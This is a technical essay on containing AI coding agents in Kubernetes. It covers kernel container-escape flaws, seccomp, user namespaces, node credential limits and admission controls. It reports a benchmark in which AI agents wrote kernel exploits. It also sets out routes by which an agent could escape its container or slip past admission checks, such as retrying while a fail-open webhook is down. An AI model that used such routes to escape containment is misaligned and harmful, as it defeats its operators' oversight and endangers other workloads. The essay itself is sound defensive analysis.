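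By then attackers were already using the flaw. Coopersmith (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, reported on 1 May that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, had added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. The deadline for action was 15 May, according to the entry reproduced by GCVE. A listing means that someone has used the flaw in an attack, but not necessarily to escape a container.

There is good evidence that the exploit can be used to escape a container. A Red Hat engineer who tried it on OpenShift, the company's Kubernetes platform, warned that "your default controls probably aren't stopping it" (Red Hat, 2026). In July, Red Hat ran it against pods hosting an AI coding agent. The two pods with their own kernels contained it, but the pod that shared the host's kernel did not, despite its strict application-level policy. In another run, a change made from an unprotected container was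 visible to a separate pod on the same node. Red Hat sells the product that supplied the separate kernels, so it has an interest in these findings, but Google's bulletin also describes container escape as a possible result.

### What default settings stopped

Dirty Frag and Fragnesia (CVE-2026-46300), both related to Copy Fail, became public within about two weeks of it. Hyunwoo Kim published Dirty Frag, which combines two flaws in the kernel's networking code, and Fragnesia came shortly afterwards. Google classed both as container breakouts.

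GKE allows a nearly controlled comparison of settings. In a Standard cluster, customers configure the nodes and Kubernetes' usual defaults apply. In an Autopilot cluster, Google manages the nodes, runs its own operating system on them and applies the default seccomp profile. The dates below are when Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* listed a fixed version, which may be later than the day that version became available.

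| Flaw | Bulletin (2026) | Standard | Autopilot with default settings | Fixed versions listed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2026-23274 | 30 April | Affected | Not affected | Same day |
| CVE-2026-31431 (Copy Fail) | 30 April | Affected | Affected | 4 May |
| CVE-2026-23351 | 1 May | Affected | Not affected | Same day |
| CVE-2026-43284 (Dirty Frag) | 11 May | Affected | Not affected | 24 June, for Google's node system |
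| CVE-2026-43500 (Dirty Frag) | 11 May | Affected on Ubuntu nodes | Not affected | None for Ubuntu nodes by 24 June |
| CVE-2026-46300 (Fragnesia) | 14 May | Affected on Ubuntu nodes | Not affected | 16 July, for Ubuntu nodes |

Two earlier bulletins from 2026 fit the same pattern. CVE-2025-39964, covered in January, affected both Autopilot and Standard clusters (Google Cloud), while CVE-2026-23111, covered in April, affected only Standard clusters (Google Cloud). Of these eight flaws, two affected Autopilot clusters with default settings.

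Autopilot's default restrictions probably stopped four of the other six vulnerabilities. The remaining two, CVE-2026-43500 and Fragnesia, did not affect Google's node operating system, whatever the seccomp profile. Google says explicitly that the profile blocked CVE-2026-43284 by preventing containers from creating a new user namespace, the same step that Docker's profile blocked in January 2022. For two more, Google warns that Autopilot customers lose the protection if they turn seccomp off or grant one particular networking capability.

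Older measurements also support using these filters. *From Hypervisor to Container* (2026), a survey of cloud security research, cites a study that classified 223 exploits. In that study, 56.82% of a set of 88 exploits worked against containers with default settings. Capabilities, seccomp and modules such as AppArmor did more to prevent privilege escalation than namespaces and resource limits did. Operators can adjust these more effective controls without replacing the container platform.

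Kubernetes still leaves seccomp off by default. Since version 1.27, operators have been able to apply the runtime's default profile to a whole node with one kubelet setting. In May 2026, Google Cloud was still advising customers to turn the profile on for all their workloads.

### A price for kernel exploits

Google has paid outsiders to attack this boundary since 2020, through a programme called kCTF. The name refers to "capture the flag", a hacking contest in which competitors prove a break-in by retrieving a secret. Researchers attacked a Kubernetes cluster that Google ran for the purpose and earned a reward for a successful kernel exploit. The maximum reward rose to $50,000 in 2021 and to $133,000 by August 2022 (Google (2023)).

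By June 2023, researchers had submitted 42 Linux kernel exploits to Google, which had paid out $1.8 million. Koczka (2023), in *Our learnings from 42 Linux kernel exploits, we are limiting io_uring*, reported that 60% of the past year's submissions used io_uring, a fairly new kernel interface for fast input and output. Those submissions accounted for about $1 million of the payments. Every submission that got past Google's experimental kernel defences also used io_uring.

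Google responded by disabling io_uring on ChromeOS and its production servers and blocking Android apps from using it. It was still only investigating a default ban for GKE Autopilot. Koczka wrote that Google considered io_uring safe "only for use by trusted components", which would exclude an AI agent that runs arbitrary code.

Forty-two successful submissions in about three years is a lot for a target that Google maintained, but some may have exploited the same flaw, and nobody recorded how many researchers tried and failed. Higher rewards also drew more attention to the kernel. The payments may be more informative. If all the money went to those 42 submissions, Google paid roughly $43,000 per exploit, which gives some idea of how much it took to interest a skilled person in the work.

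On 14 June 2023 Google stopped accepting kernel exploits in kCTF and moved them to a successor, kernelCTF (Google's *kCTF VRP Setup*). KernelCTF has separate targets for a recent long-term kernel, a kernel with experimental defences and the kernel configuration that GKE uses. Both public and unknown flaws can qualify, but only the first submission wins on each version of the long-term kernel, which Google replaces every two to four weeks on average. Under rules written when Linux 6.1 was the long-term target, Google disabled io_uring and offered a base reward of $21,337. The 2023 totals do not include kernelCTF submissions.

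AI agents are changing how much effort it takes to exploit the Linux kernel. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 193 kernel flaws from kernelCTF and from syzbot, an automated bug-finding service. Each agent received a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it, and had two hours to turn them into a working exploit. The agent ran as a restricted process inside a virtual machine and had to break through the kernel to get the flag. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded on 22 flaws and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 12, while no other model succeeded on more than one.

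These runs had standard defences turned off. Wang and colleagues then repeated the successful tasks with the kernel loaded at a random address and access to user namespaces restricted. The counts fell to 8 and 3, together about a third of the original successes. Some of the drop may be due to chance, since they retried each task only once. They also enabled both defences together, so the test doesn't show how much each contributed.

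GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task across the whole benchmark, which also covers ordinary programs and a browser engine, or about $260 for each of its 120 successes. Kernel exploits probably cost more, and an agent that starts with a known flaw has an easier job than most bounty hunters. Even so, the gap between $260 and $43,000 is large enough to matter. Agents also didn't always use the flaw they were given. GPT-5.5 captured 90 flags across the benchmark by some other route, often through a more useful flaw nearby.

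### User namespaces remove root and add kernel code

The runc maintainers most strongly recommended user namespaces, which remove a container's root privileges on the host. *From Hypervisor to Container* cites an analysis in which a defence based on them blocked seven of nine working exploits. All nine relied on parts of the host being exposed inside the container. In such cases, the process's user ID on the host matters a great deal.

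User namespaces can also make kernel flaws easier to exploit. A process that creates a new user namespace gets root's capabilities inside it. Those capabilities do not extend to the host, but they let the process ask the kernel to mount file systems or set up networks, which exposes a large amount of kernel code that the process could not previously reach. CVE-2022-0185 and CVE-2026-43284 were both in code of this kind. Under the kernelCTF rules, Google offered an extra $20,000 for an exploit against the long-term kernel that worked without unprivileged user namespaces. On the GKE configuration, it halved the reward if an exploit used either user namespaces or io_uring.

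Operators do not have to choose between these effects, because placing a pod in a user namespace is a separate decision from letting code inside the pod create more of them. For an agent, it makes sense to have the kubelet place the pod in a user namespace at startup and to use the default seccomp profile to block code inside the pod from creating others. Granting the pod extra capabilities loses part of the benefit, since even capabilities confined to the pod's namespace expose more kernel code.

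Kubernetes has made user namespaces available by default since version 1.33, released in April 2025. The node needs a recent kernel and container runtime. Each pod's specification still has to request a user namespace, so a cluster can support the feature while none of its agents use it.

User namespaces would probably not stop Copy Fail. They take away root on the host, but the attack starts from an unprivileged process and does not need it.

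### Is a well-kept kernel good enough?

The case for relying on a shared kernel is stronger than the list of flaws suggests. Six of the eight flaws above did not affect Autopilot clusters in their default configuration. Copy Fail did, but Google listed a fixed version within four days of its bulletin, and operators could apply a mitigation before that. Removing a single interface, io_uring, would have blocked most of the previous year's kCTF submissions as written, though some of those researchers would no doubt have found another way in. In *ExploitGym*, the standard defences stopped most of the kernel exploits that the best agents had produced.

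In its bulletins on Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, Google tells customers not to rely on containers as a security boundary because "container breakout vulnerabilities are very common". It recommends GKE Sandbox, which puts a separate kernel layer between the workload and the host. Google has an interest in recommending its own feature, but it also runs the clusters and is admitting a weakness in its ordinary service.

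The strongest evidence for Google's position is how long fixes can take. The fix for Copy Fail came comparatively quickly, but Google listed fixes for Dirty Frag on its own node system 44 days after the bulletin, and for Fragnesia on Ubuntu nodes after 63 days. In 2025, the fix for CVE-2025-38350 on Ubuntu nodes took 29 days (Google Cloud's *Security Bulletins*). Seccomp gave protection during some of these gaps, but an operator cannot know in advance whether the profile will block the code containing the next flaw.

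Monitoring may help in the meantime. Red Hat argues that exploits for these related flaws leave similar traces, such as a web application suddenly creating user namespaces. This signal is useful for a web application because its behaviour varies little from day to day. Unusual behaviour is harder to define for a coding agent, which routinely compiles programs and runs unfamiliar scripts.

The shared kernel was not a reliable boundary for agents in spring 2026. For several days, a reliable exploit for a kernel flaw was public, attackers were using the flaw, and the default seccomp profile did not block it. Hardening the kernel still helps because it reduces many possible escapes to a few. That may be enough for a team that runs its own agents on its own data and accepts some risk, but not for agents that run hostile code next to other people's workloads. Giving each such agent its own node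 would protect those workloads from a kernel flaw, but the kubelet's credential would still be on the agent's node.

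## NodeRestriction: limiting what one node can do

An agent that has escaped into its node can use the kubelet's credential to send requests to the API server as that node. This has happened in practice. The intrusion at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, involved the use of a node's identity in July 2026. Two checks in the API server, the Node authorizer and NodeRestriction, limit what an agent can do with such a credential.

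### What a node could reach in Kubernetes 1.6

Liggitt's *Scoped Kubelet API Access*, the design proposal for both checks, lists a kubelet's few duties as keeping its node's record up to date, running the pods assigned to the node and reporting their status. To start a pod, the kubelet also has to read the objects the pod's specification refers to, such as Secrets, storage volumes and ConfigMaps (which hold ordinary settings).

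In Kubernetes 1.6, every kubelet could read and change every node and pod record in the cluster and read every Secret. An intruder on any node could collect the passwords of workloads on all the others.

RBAC alone was a poor fit because operators would have needed separate roles for each node and a way to rewrite them whenever a pod started or moved. Authorization does not inspect a request's contents, and admission controllers do not handle reads, so Liggitt proposed an authorizer to limit reads and an admission controller to limit writes.

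### Reads: the Node authorizer

The authorizer handles a kubelet's request in three steps.

1. It identifies the node. The credential must belong to the group `system:nodes` and carry a username that includes the node's name.
2. It compares the request with a fixed list of actions that any kubelet may take.
3. If the request is for a Secret, a ConfigMap or storage, it follows the links from the node to its pods, and from those pods to the objects they refer to. It approves the request only if one of these links leads to the object.

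Suppose node-1 runs two pods. One contains a coding agent and refers to a Secret called git-token, and the other produces reports and refers to a Secret called reports-db. A third pod, on node-2, handles billing and refers to a Secret called payment-key. The pods and their Secrets are in the same Kubernetes namespace, along with a Secret called backup-key that no pod refers to.

| Object that node-1 asks to read | Answer | Reason |
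|---|---|---|
| git-token | Allowed | The agent's pod runs on node-1 |
| reports-db | Allowed | The reporting pod runs on node-1 |
| payment-key | Refused | Only the billing pod uses it, and that pod runs on node-2 |
| backup-key | Refused | No pod on node-1 refers to it |
| The billing pod's record | Refused in current versions | The pod runs on node-2 |

Inside its container, the agent would normally have only git-token. If it controls the node, it also has reports-db. The shared namespace doesn't affect which secrets the node can read. But if the scheduler later places a second copy of the billing pod on node-1, the node can then read payment-key, even though nobody has edited a permission.

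The rule in the last row of the table is recent. Liggitt left restricting access to other nodes' pod records to future work, and the narrower rule was first enabled by default in version 1.32, as a beta feature, according to Kubernetes' *Using Node Authorization*. It became stable in 1.34. Before 1.32, any node could by default read every pod's specification. A specification shows which Secrets a workload uses and where the workload runs, though it does not contain the Secrets themselves.

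Old configuration can undo these limits. The API server checks its authorizers in order, and a later one can approve what the Node authorizer refused. Clusters first installed before version 1.7 may still have an RBAC binding that gives all nodes the old, broad role, and Liggitt warned that the limits on Secrets have no effect until the operator removes that binding. Some older deployments gave kubelets credentials that don't name a node. The Node authorizer does not cover those kubelets, so another rule has to authorize them, and NodeRestriction does not limit them.

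### Writes: NodeRestriction

NodeRestriction allows a kubelet to change only its own node's record and the pods assigned to that node, according to Kubernetes' guide to admission control. The kubelet may not delete the node's record, or change or remove the node's taints, which are marks that keep pods away.

A kubelet can create only mirror pods, which are API server records of pods that the node started from its own local files. In Liggitt's design, a mirror pod cannot refer to a Secret, a service account or a storage claim. Without that rule, a node could gain access to a Secret by creating a mirror pod that refers to it, because the Node authorizer releases whatever a node's pods refer to. For existing pods, a node can update the status but not the specification, according to *KEP-1314*, a Kubernetes Enhancement Proposal (the project's form of design document). A compromised node can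 still report false statuses for its own pods or delete them, though an intruder with root could disrupt those pods anyway.

The API server does not turn on the NodeRestriction admission controller by default in version 1.36. Some installation tools turn it on, but anyone who configures an API server by hand has to add it. The Node authorizer alone limits what a kubelet can read but still lets it write to other nodes' records.

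### Labels, taints and who may set them

Operators often separate workloads by running them on different nodes. A label is a name and value on a node's record, and a pod's specification can require a node with a particular label. A taint keeps every pod off a node unless the pod's specification tolerates that taint. An operator might taint the nodes that run agents, to keep other pods off them, and label a second group of nodes for sensitive work.

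Originally, each kubelet had full control of its own node's labels. Kubernetes' *KEP-279* describes a company that keeps an application with personal data on dedicated nodes. If an intruder on another node could add the label that marks dedicated nodes, the scheduler would send the application there. The intruder could attract a public web server in the same way and get the private key to its certificate. The Node authorizer would not prevent this, because a node is entitled to the Secrets of any pod running on it.

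Since Kubernetes 1.13, NodeRestriction has reserved the prefix `node-restriction.kubernetes.io/` for administrators. Kubelets cannot add, change or remove labels that begin with it. They also can't set labels that assign a node a role in the cluster, or most other labels under Kubernetes' own prefixes. The exceptions include labels for the node's hostname, processor type, region and zone.

The kubelet can still change labels outside the project's prefixes. KEP-279 considered restricting these too, but that would have been much more disruptive for people who already used them, and restricting other organisations' labels "didn't seem proper". If a company separates its agents with its own label, such as `pool=agents`, NodeRestriction does not protect that label. The scheduler treats it exactly like a reserved one, so the difference does not show in ordinary use. The kubelet can also change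 region and zone labels. An operator can write a custom admission check to guard more labels, although such checks had a flaw in 2021 (CVE-2021-25735).

Protecting a node's labels also does not restrict which nodes a pod can request. Whoever writes a pod's specification chooses which node labels it requires and which taints it tolerates, so an agent with permission to create pods can request placement on nodes that run sensitive ones. Two other admission controllers address this. PodNodeSelector restricts the pods in a Kubernetes namespace to nodes with certain labels, and PodTolerationRestriction limits which taints they may tolerate. Kubernetes introduced them in versions 1.5 and 1.7, but still classes both as alpha features and leaves them off by default.

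### Flaws in the node boundary

CVE-2020-8559, announced on 15 July 2020, was a flaw in the Kubernetes API server (Allclair, *Kubernetes*, 2020). A client could follow a redirect from a compromised node while still using the credentials of the original request, which could lead to the compromise of other nodes. The flaw affected versions 1.18.0 to 1.18.5, 1.17.0 to 1.17.8 and everything up to 1.16.12, and was fixed in 1.18.6, 1.17.9 and 1.16.13. The project rated it medium, but said to treat it as high where clusters shared a certificate authority and credentials. OpenCVE's *CVE-2020-8559* (2020) gives the score as 6.4. NodeRestriction would not have stopped the attack, because it limits requests made under a node's identity and this flaw exposed the credentials of whoever made the original request.

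The next two flaws were in NodeRestriction itself. Zhang (2025) announced the first, *CVE-2025-4563*, on 18 June 2025. It involved dynamic resource allocation, a feature that lets pods claim devices such as GPUs. When a node updated a pod's status, NodeRestriction checked these claims, but it did not check them when a node created a mirror pod. The flaw had a severity score of 2.7 and affected versions 1.32.0 to 1.32.5 and 1.33.0 to 1.33.1. Versions 1.32.6 and 1.33.2 fixed it. Only clusters that had turned the feature on and used pods started from local files were vulnerable.

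CVE-2025-5187 followed on 13 August. NodeRestriction did not stop a node from changing its record's owner references, so a compromised node could delete the record and create it again with different taints or labels (Herz, 2025). The flaw, which scored 6.7, affected versions up to 1.31.11, 1.32.7 and 1.33.3. The fixes are in 1.31.12, 1.32.8 and 1.33.4, and the advisory lists none for older series. Clusters running another admission controller, OwnerReferencesPermissionEnforcement, were safe, but that controller is also off by default and applies to every user and every kind of object.

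The Kubernetes project's advisories for the first nine months of 2026 report no flaw in the Node authorizer or NodeRestriction. The official CVE list, as updated on 26 August, has no 2026 entry for either, and three advisories from late September concern other components. Last Week in Kubernetes Development's *Week Ending September 27, 2026* (2026) describes a flaw in the controller for StatefulSets, a type of workload, and another in the handling of storage paths on Windows nodes. Yadav (2026) announced the third flaw in *CVE-2026-19444*. It affects only people who copy files out of containers to a Windows computer.

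### What the modest scores leave out

The scores for all three flaws rate the required privilege as high because the attacker must already control a node. Red Hat disputed this for CVE-2025-4563 and proposed a score of 5.9. It argued that the required privilege should count as low because a node has limited permissions in the API, and that the flaw could expose sensitive devices. Zhang replied that nodes can read Secrets and create service account tokens, which gives them far more access than the administrator of a single namespace has. Zhang added that the kubelet would not start the pod in question, so an attacker would not get the device.

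Zhang has the better description of what a node can do. Red Hat now seems to agree, since its own entry for the August flaw, *CVE-2025-5187*, lists the required privilege as high. But changing that entry from high to low raises the CVSS score to 7.1 for CVE-2020-8559 and 8.3 for CVE-2025-5187, which moves both flaws from medium to high severity.

An operator has more reason to ask whether the cluster's design relies on containing a compromised node. Allclair's advisory said the flaw affected only clusters with shared credentials and those who "treat the node as a security boundary". Operators who give agents their own nodes because they don't trust the shared kernel are treating the node that way. These scores are too low for them, because a compromised node is the scenario they planned for.

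The severity of CVE-2025-5187 depends on how a cluster assigns pods to nodes. The flaw gives an attacker little extra if any pod may run on any node, because the scheduler may send a sensitive pod to the compromised node anyway. It matters more in clusters that use taints to keep other workloads off the agents' nodes, because it undoes that separation. Red Hat notes that an attacker may be able to control which pods run on the compromised node, and the Node authorizer would then release those pods' Secrets as designed. A medium score may be a fair average, but operators who had separated their workloads had the most to lose. CISA, whose assessment GCVE (2025) reproduces, recorded no known exploitation but rated the technical impact "total".

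Reserved labels would probably have protected sensitive pods better than taints. Under the rules in KEP-279, NodeRestriction checks reserved labels both when a node creates its record and when it updates it. A node that came back with a new record should therefore have been able to drop a reserved label but not acquire one. Sensitive pods that required a reserved label would have stayed off that node, but nothing would have kept off pods that had relied only on a taint. For agents, it is safer to use both and rely on the reserved label.

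### Which tokens a node may request

Besides reading Secrets, a kubelet asks the API server to issue service account tokens for its pods. Each token is valid for a limited time, for a particular pod and for an audience, the service meant to accept it (Kubernetes' *KEP-1205* set out these limits). The audience is often the API server, but it can also be an outside service, such as a cloud provider's vault from which the pod fetches passwords.

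For years, when a kubelet requested a service account token, the API server checked only that some pod on the node used that service account. The kubelet could therefore request a token for any audience, as Kubernetes' *KEP-4412* (2024) explains. If the reporting pod on node-1 shared its service account with a backup pod on node-2, anyone in control of node-1 could have obtained a token for the cloud vault, even if only the backup pod used the vault.

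ServiceAccountNodeAudienceRestriction, a setting that NodeRestriction enforces, closes this gap. It lets a kubelet request tokens only for audiences that pods on its node already refer to, either in their own token settings or through a storage driver, plus any that an administrator allows through RBAC. In the example, the API server would refuse node-1's request for a vault token. KEP-4412 says the setting reached beta in version 1.32, but a Kubernetes (2025) blog post says 1.33.

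Even with the setting, a node can obtain every token that its pods legitimately use, including tokens for the API server, which carry whatever permissions RBAC has given the account. The setting also has no effect in a cluster that runs without NodeRestriction, which does the checking. Administrators can also grant exceptions that are too broad. The example rules in KEP-4412 include one that allows any audience for any service account, which cancels the restriction.

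These exceptions support a newer feature that lets a kubelet download a container image using the pod's own identity. The alternatives are a long-lived password stored in the cluster or a credential kept on the node, which gives every pod there access to the same private images. When the exceptions are narrow, the feature reduces what an attacker can obtain from a compromised node.

Kubernetes' *KEP-4193* proposed writing the node's name into each pod's token, so that an outside service could compare it with the caller's identity and detect a token copied elsewhere. This helps only where the service can verify which node is calling.

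### What a node holds by design

A kubelet needs a pod's credentials to start it, so even if both checks work perfectly, whoever controls a node has the Secrets and tokens of every pod on it. The damage from a compromised node depends on which pods the scheduler put there. By default, the scheduler places pods based on factors such as free memory and processor time, regardless of how sensitive their Secrets are.

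Suppose a cluster has 20 nodes and a payment service runs as two copies on different nodes. An intruder who gains control of a random node has a 10% chance of finding the payment key there. With ten copies on different nodes, the chance is 50%. For programs that run on every node, such as those that handle networking or monitoring, the chance of finding their keys is 100%, and some of these programs have powerful service accounts. If the operator confines agents to four nodes and keeps the payment service off them, an agent that takes over its node does not get the payment key, provided that the node cannot get the service's pods scheduled onto it.

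The Node authorizer bases access only on where pods are now, but an intruder can keep a copy of anything the node was once allowed to read. A database password copied from a Secret generally works until somebody changes it, unlike a token, which expires. Besides removing the node from the cluster, the operator therefore has to replace every Secret that the node's pods used while the intruder was there. That list grows with each pod the scheduler sends to the node.

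The list of credentials is shortest when each agent has its own node, because it then includes only the agent's own credentials and those of the programs that run on every node. This is expensive for agents that are idle most of the time.

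## Admission controllers as a barrier and as a target

An agent whose service account can create pods can request a privileged one, which would let it control a node without escaping from its own container. A privileged pod has almost as much power over its node as a root process outside any container. RBAC would approve the request, so only admission control can stop it. NodeRestriction would not help, because it limits only kubelets.

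### Built-in checks, webhooks and policies

Kubernetes compiles a set of admission controllers into the API server, and only a cluster administrator can configure them. Kubernetes 1.35 enables 19 of them by default. Most have a narrow purpose. CertificateSubjectRestriction, for example, rejects requests for a client certificate in the group `system:masters`, whose members can do anything in the cluster.

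Operators can add their own rules with an admission webhook, a separate server that often runs as pods in the same cluster. When a request matches the webhook's configuration, the API server sends it the object and the user's name and waits for a reply. According to Kubernetes' *Dynamic Admission Control*, mutating webhooks run first and may change the object, for example by adding a missing security setting. Validating webhooks then check the final version and can only accept or reject it. Many operators install a policy engine such as Kyverno or OPA Gatekeeper, which acts as the webhook and applies the operator's rules.

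A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy is a rule that runs inside the API server. The operator writes it in the Common Expression Language (CEL), a small language for conditions such as "no container in this pod is privileged". These policies first appeared in Kubernetes 1.26 and, according to Kubernetes' *Validating Admission Policy*, became stable in 1.30. Kubernetes (2023) describes them as a compromise. Unlike a webhook, a policy cannot call an outside service to check whether an image has a valid signature, but it does not depend on a second server. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* recommends CEL rules wherever they are sufficient.

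### What Pod Security Admission forbids

Pod Security Admission is the most useful built-in check for agents. It applies one of the three levels defined in Kubernetes' *Pod Security Standards*. Privileged has no restrictions and is for trusted system software. Baseline blocks known ways of gaining privileges but accepts a pod with default settings. Restricted follows current hardening advice, but some software will not run under it.

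| Setting | Baseline | Restricted |
|---|---|---|
| Privileged containers | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Sharing the host's network or process list | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Mounting a directory from the host | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Other storage volumes | Any type | Only eight listed types |
| Capabilities | A pod may add only those on a list of 13 | A pod must drop all, and may add back only the one for low-numbered network ports |
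| Seccomp | A pod may leave it unset, but not turn it off explicitly | A pod must have a profile |
| Running as root | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Gaining extra privileges when a program starts | Allowed | Forbidden |

Both levels also stop a pod from turning off the default AppArmor profile or changing kernel settings that affect the whole node.

For agents, Restricted is much stricter than Baseline. Baseline lets a pod run as root, which attackers needed to exploit two of the November 2025 runc flaws. It also lets a pod run without the seccomp filter that probably prevented exploitation of several of the 2026 kernel flaws. Restricted forbids both. Neither level requires a user namespace, so an operator who wants one for every agent has to add a separate rule.

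Kubernetes' pod security check is on by default, but it restricts nothing until an operator chooses a level, usually by labelling a namespace. Kubernetes' *Pod Security Admission* describes three modes. "Enforce" rejects a pod that breaks the rules, "audit" records the violation in the audit log, and "warn" sends a warning to whoever made the request. "Audit" and "warn" still let the pod start, and an agent can ignore the warning.

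### A privileged pod that RBAC allows

Suppose a coding agent works in a Kubernetes namespace called `agents`, where the operator enforces the Restricted Pod Security Standard. The agent's service account, `coder`, may create pods there because the agent needs them for tests. The agent requests a pod with a privileged container.

The API server authenticates the token as `coder`. RBAC approves the request because a role lets `coder` create pods in `agents`. Pod Security Admission then reads the label on `agents`, compares it with the pod's settings and rejects the request. The agent receives an error, and the API server stores nothing, so the scheduler has no pod to place. If the operator had chosen "warn" instead of "enforce", the privileged pod could have started. The Hugging Face cluster admitted a privileged pod during the July 2026 intrusion.

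Now suppose `coder` can also create Deployments, which are objects that describe a pod and how many copies of it should run. Enforcement covers only pods, so the API server accepts a Deployment that describes a privileged pod. A controller, a Kubernetes program with its own service account, then tries to create the copies. Pod Security Admission rejects each one, so the Deployment exists but never has any pods.

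This second rejection happens only if the rules apply to the controller. Operators can exempt particular users, and the Kubernetes documentation warns that exempting a controller's account in effect exempts everyone who can create the objects it handles. The label also needs protection, because an agent that could edit its own namespace object could lower the level that applies to its pods.

### When a webhook does not answer

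Pod Security Admission runs inside the API server, so it is available whenever the API server is. A webhook, however, can crash or lose its network connection. If it does, the API server waits 10 seconds by default and then follows the webhook's failure policy. The default policy, "Fail", rejects the request (failing closed), while "Ignore" lets it continue (failing open).

Failing closed makes the cluster less available, while failing open means, in the Kubernetes project's words, "negating the use of the feature for policy enforcement". Gatekeeper's *Failing Closed* describes an extreme case in which somebody deletes every node in a cluster, which also stops Gatekeeper's pods. Adding a node then requires Gatekeeper's approval, but Gatekeeper cannot start without a node. Egan's *How a simple admission webhook lead to a cluster outage* describes a smaller failure, in which a misconfigured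 webhook disrupted a development cluster that many teams used for testing.

In version 3.17, Gatekeeper fails open by default and relies on a later audit to find objects that should not have been admitted. This is reasonable for honest mistakes, since few people will deploy something forbidden in the minutes when the webhook is down, but it is a poor defense against a probing agent. A webhook that is unavailable 0.1% of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month, and an agent that retried a rejected request every minute would almost certainly get it through. The audit might find the resulting pod, but only after it had run.

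An attacker may also be able to cause the outage by overwhelming the webhook with requests, as Kubernetes' *Securing Admission Controllers* (2022) warns. It suggests a compromise in which critical rules fail closed and less important ones fail open. In a cluster with agents, a ban on privileged pods is critical. It is safer still in Pod Security Admission or a ValidatingAdmissionPolicy, where there is no separate server to overwhelm. A ValidatingAdmissionPolicy's failure policy covers errors in the rule and, like a webhook's, rejects by default.

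### Who can delete a rule

An administrator breaks the deadlock in Gatekeeper's example by deleting the webhook's configuration. This normally works because Kubernetes does not send changes to webhook configurations through admission webhooks. For the same reason, no webhook can stop someone who has permission to delete its configuration. The 2022 guidance therefore reserves that permission for cluster administrators.

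Ordinary policies are also missing while a cluster starts up, because they are API objects that someone has to create first. This gap can be long when an operator restores a cluster from a backup. An alpha feature in version 1.36 of Kubernetes (2026) closes it by having the API server load admission rules from files on its own disk before it accepts any requests. Not even a cluster-admin can delete these rules through the API, and an operator can use one to protect the ordinary policies from changes. A mistake in such a rule does not lock out the operator, who can fix it by editing the file.

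File-based rules cannot refer to other objects in the cluster, and an operator with several API servers has to keep the files identical on all of them. These rules would help most if an agent obtained a cluster-admin's token, because the agent could no longer begin by removing them.

### Checks that missed a route

A pod's specification can contain three separate lists of containers: ordinary containers, init containers that run first to prepare the pod, and ephemeral containers added to a running pod for debugging. A rule about containers has to cover all three. The sample policy against privileged containers in the 1.36 announcement joins the lists before checking them. A rule that omits one list still works in everyday use, but it doesn't check the containers in that list, so a forbidden container can get through.

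Kubernetes' own checks had this problem. *CVE-2023-2727* (Zhang, 2023) reported that ImagePolicyWebhook, a built-in controller that checks with an outside service whether a pod may use an image, did not cover ephemeral containers. *CVE-2023-2728* (Zhang, 2023), announced the same day, reported the same omission in the ServiceAccount controller, which can limit the Secrets a pod may use. Ten months later, *CVE-2024-3177* (Zhang, 2024) reported that this limit also missed `envFrom`, a field that can copy a whole Secret into a container's environment variables.

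The earliest of the four flaws had a different cause. A validating webhook can compare the old and new versions of an object, for example to prevent the removal of a particular label from a node. *CVE-2021-25735* (Allclair, 2021) reports that the webhook did not receive the right old values for certain fields of a node's record, so an update it should have rejected could pass. Kubelet requests that went through NodeRestriction were not affected.

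| Flaw | Announced | What the check missed | CVSS | Fixed in (earlier versions affected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-25735 | 14 April 2021 | Old values in a node's record | 6.5 | 1.21.0, 1.20.6, 1.19.10, 1.18.18 |
| CVE-2023-2727 | 14 June 2023 | Images in ephemeral containers | 6.5 | 1.27.3, 1.26.6, 1.25.11, 1.24.15 |
| CVE-2023-2728 | 14 June 2023 | Secrets in ephemeral containers | 6.5 | 1.27.3, 1.26.6, 1.25.11, 1.24.15 |
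| CVE-2024-3177 | 16 April 2024 | Secrets copied through `envFrom` | 2.7 | 1.29.4, 1.28.9, 1.27.13 |

Each score is based on the assumption that the attacker already has high privileges. That assumption is a poor fit for an agent whose operator lets it create pods as part of its work, because the admission rule may be the only thing preventing it from using a forbidden image or Secret.

Several of these failures arose because Kubernetes added features that existing checks did not cover. Ephemeral containers came after both of the checks that missed them. CVE-2025-4563, the NodeRestriction flaw of June 2025, followed the same pattern with dynamic resource allocation. But the `envFrom` field had existed for years by 2024, so the failure to check it looks more like an oversight.

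Rules that operators write can fall behind in the same way. The project's advice on webhooks gives the example of sidecar containers, helpers that run alongside a pod's main container. Version 1.29 changed the pod specification to support them, and a webhook written earlier might not handle the change. Kubernetes has had to extend its own standards too. Since version 1.34, Baseline and Restricted have forbidden pods from naming another host in their health checks. An operator can pin a Kubernetes namespace to an older version of the standards, which avoids surprises during upgrades but leaves out later rules.

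Lists of what is permitted hold up better than lists of what is prohibited, as Saltzer and Schroeder argued in 1975. The Restricted policy lists the volume types a pod may use, so it would reject a new type until someone approved it. Among volume types, Baseline forbids only host directories, so it would accept the new one. This is a good reason to prefer Restricted for an agent that can read the release notes and try every new field, even where Baseline blocks every known danger.

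Label selectors create another gap. An operator can configure the API server to send a webhook only objects with certain labels, but the person who creates an object usually chooses its labels and so can skip the check by changing them. The Kubernetes documentation therefore advises operators to use these selectors only for optional webhooks.

### ingress-nginx: the check as the way in

In those cases an agent would have got past an admission check. In March 2025, researchers from Wiz showed that an attacker could also use an admission controller to gain access to the cluster.

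An ingress controller routes web traffic from outside the cluster to the right pods. The ingress-nginx controller, which the Kubernetes project maintained, did this by turning users' Ingress objects into settings for the nginx web server. It included a validating webhook that warned users about faulty Ingress objects before they took effect.

On 24 March 2025 the ingress-nginx maintainers fixed five flaws. Four were in how the controller handled particular nginx settings, and attackers normally needed permission to create an Ingress object to exploit them. The fifth, CVE-2025-1974, removed that requirement. According to Kubernetes' *Ingress-nginx CVE-2025-1974* (2025), anything on the pod network could inject settings through the webhook without credentials. In *Multiple vulnerabilities in ingress-nginx*, Sable (2025) gave the flaw a score of 9.8 and warned that attackers could run their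 own code as the controller. In a default installation, the controller's credential could read every Secret in the cluster.

The flaw affected version 1.12.0 and all versions before 1.11.5, and was fixed in 1.12.1 and 1.11.5. The maintainers told operators to turn the webhook off until they could upgrade, because their clusters were safer without that admission check.

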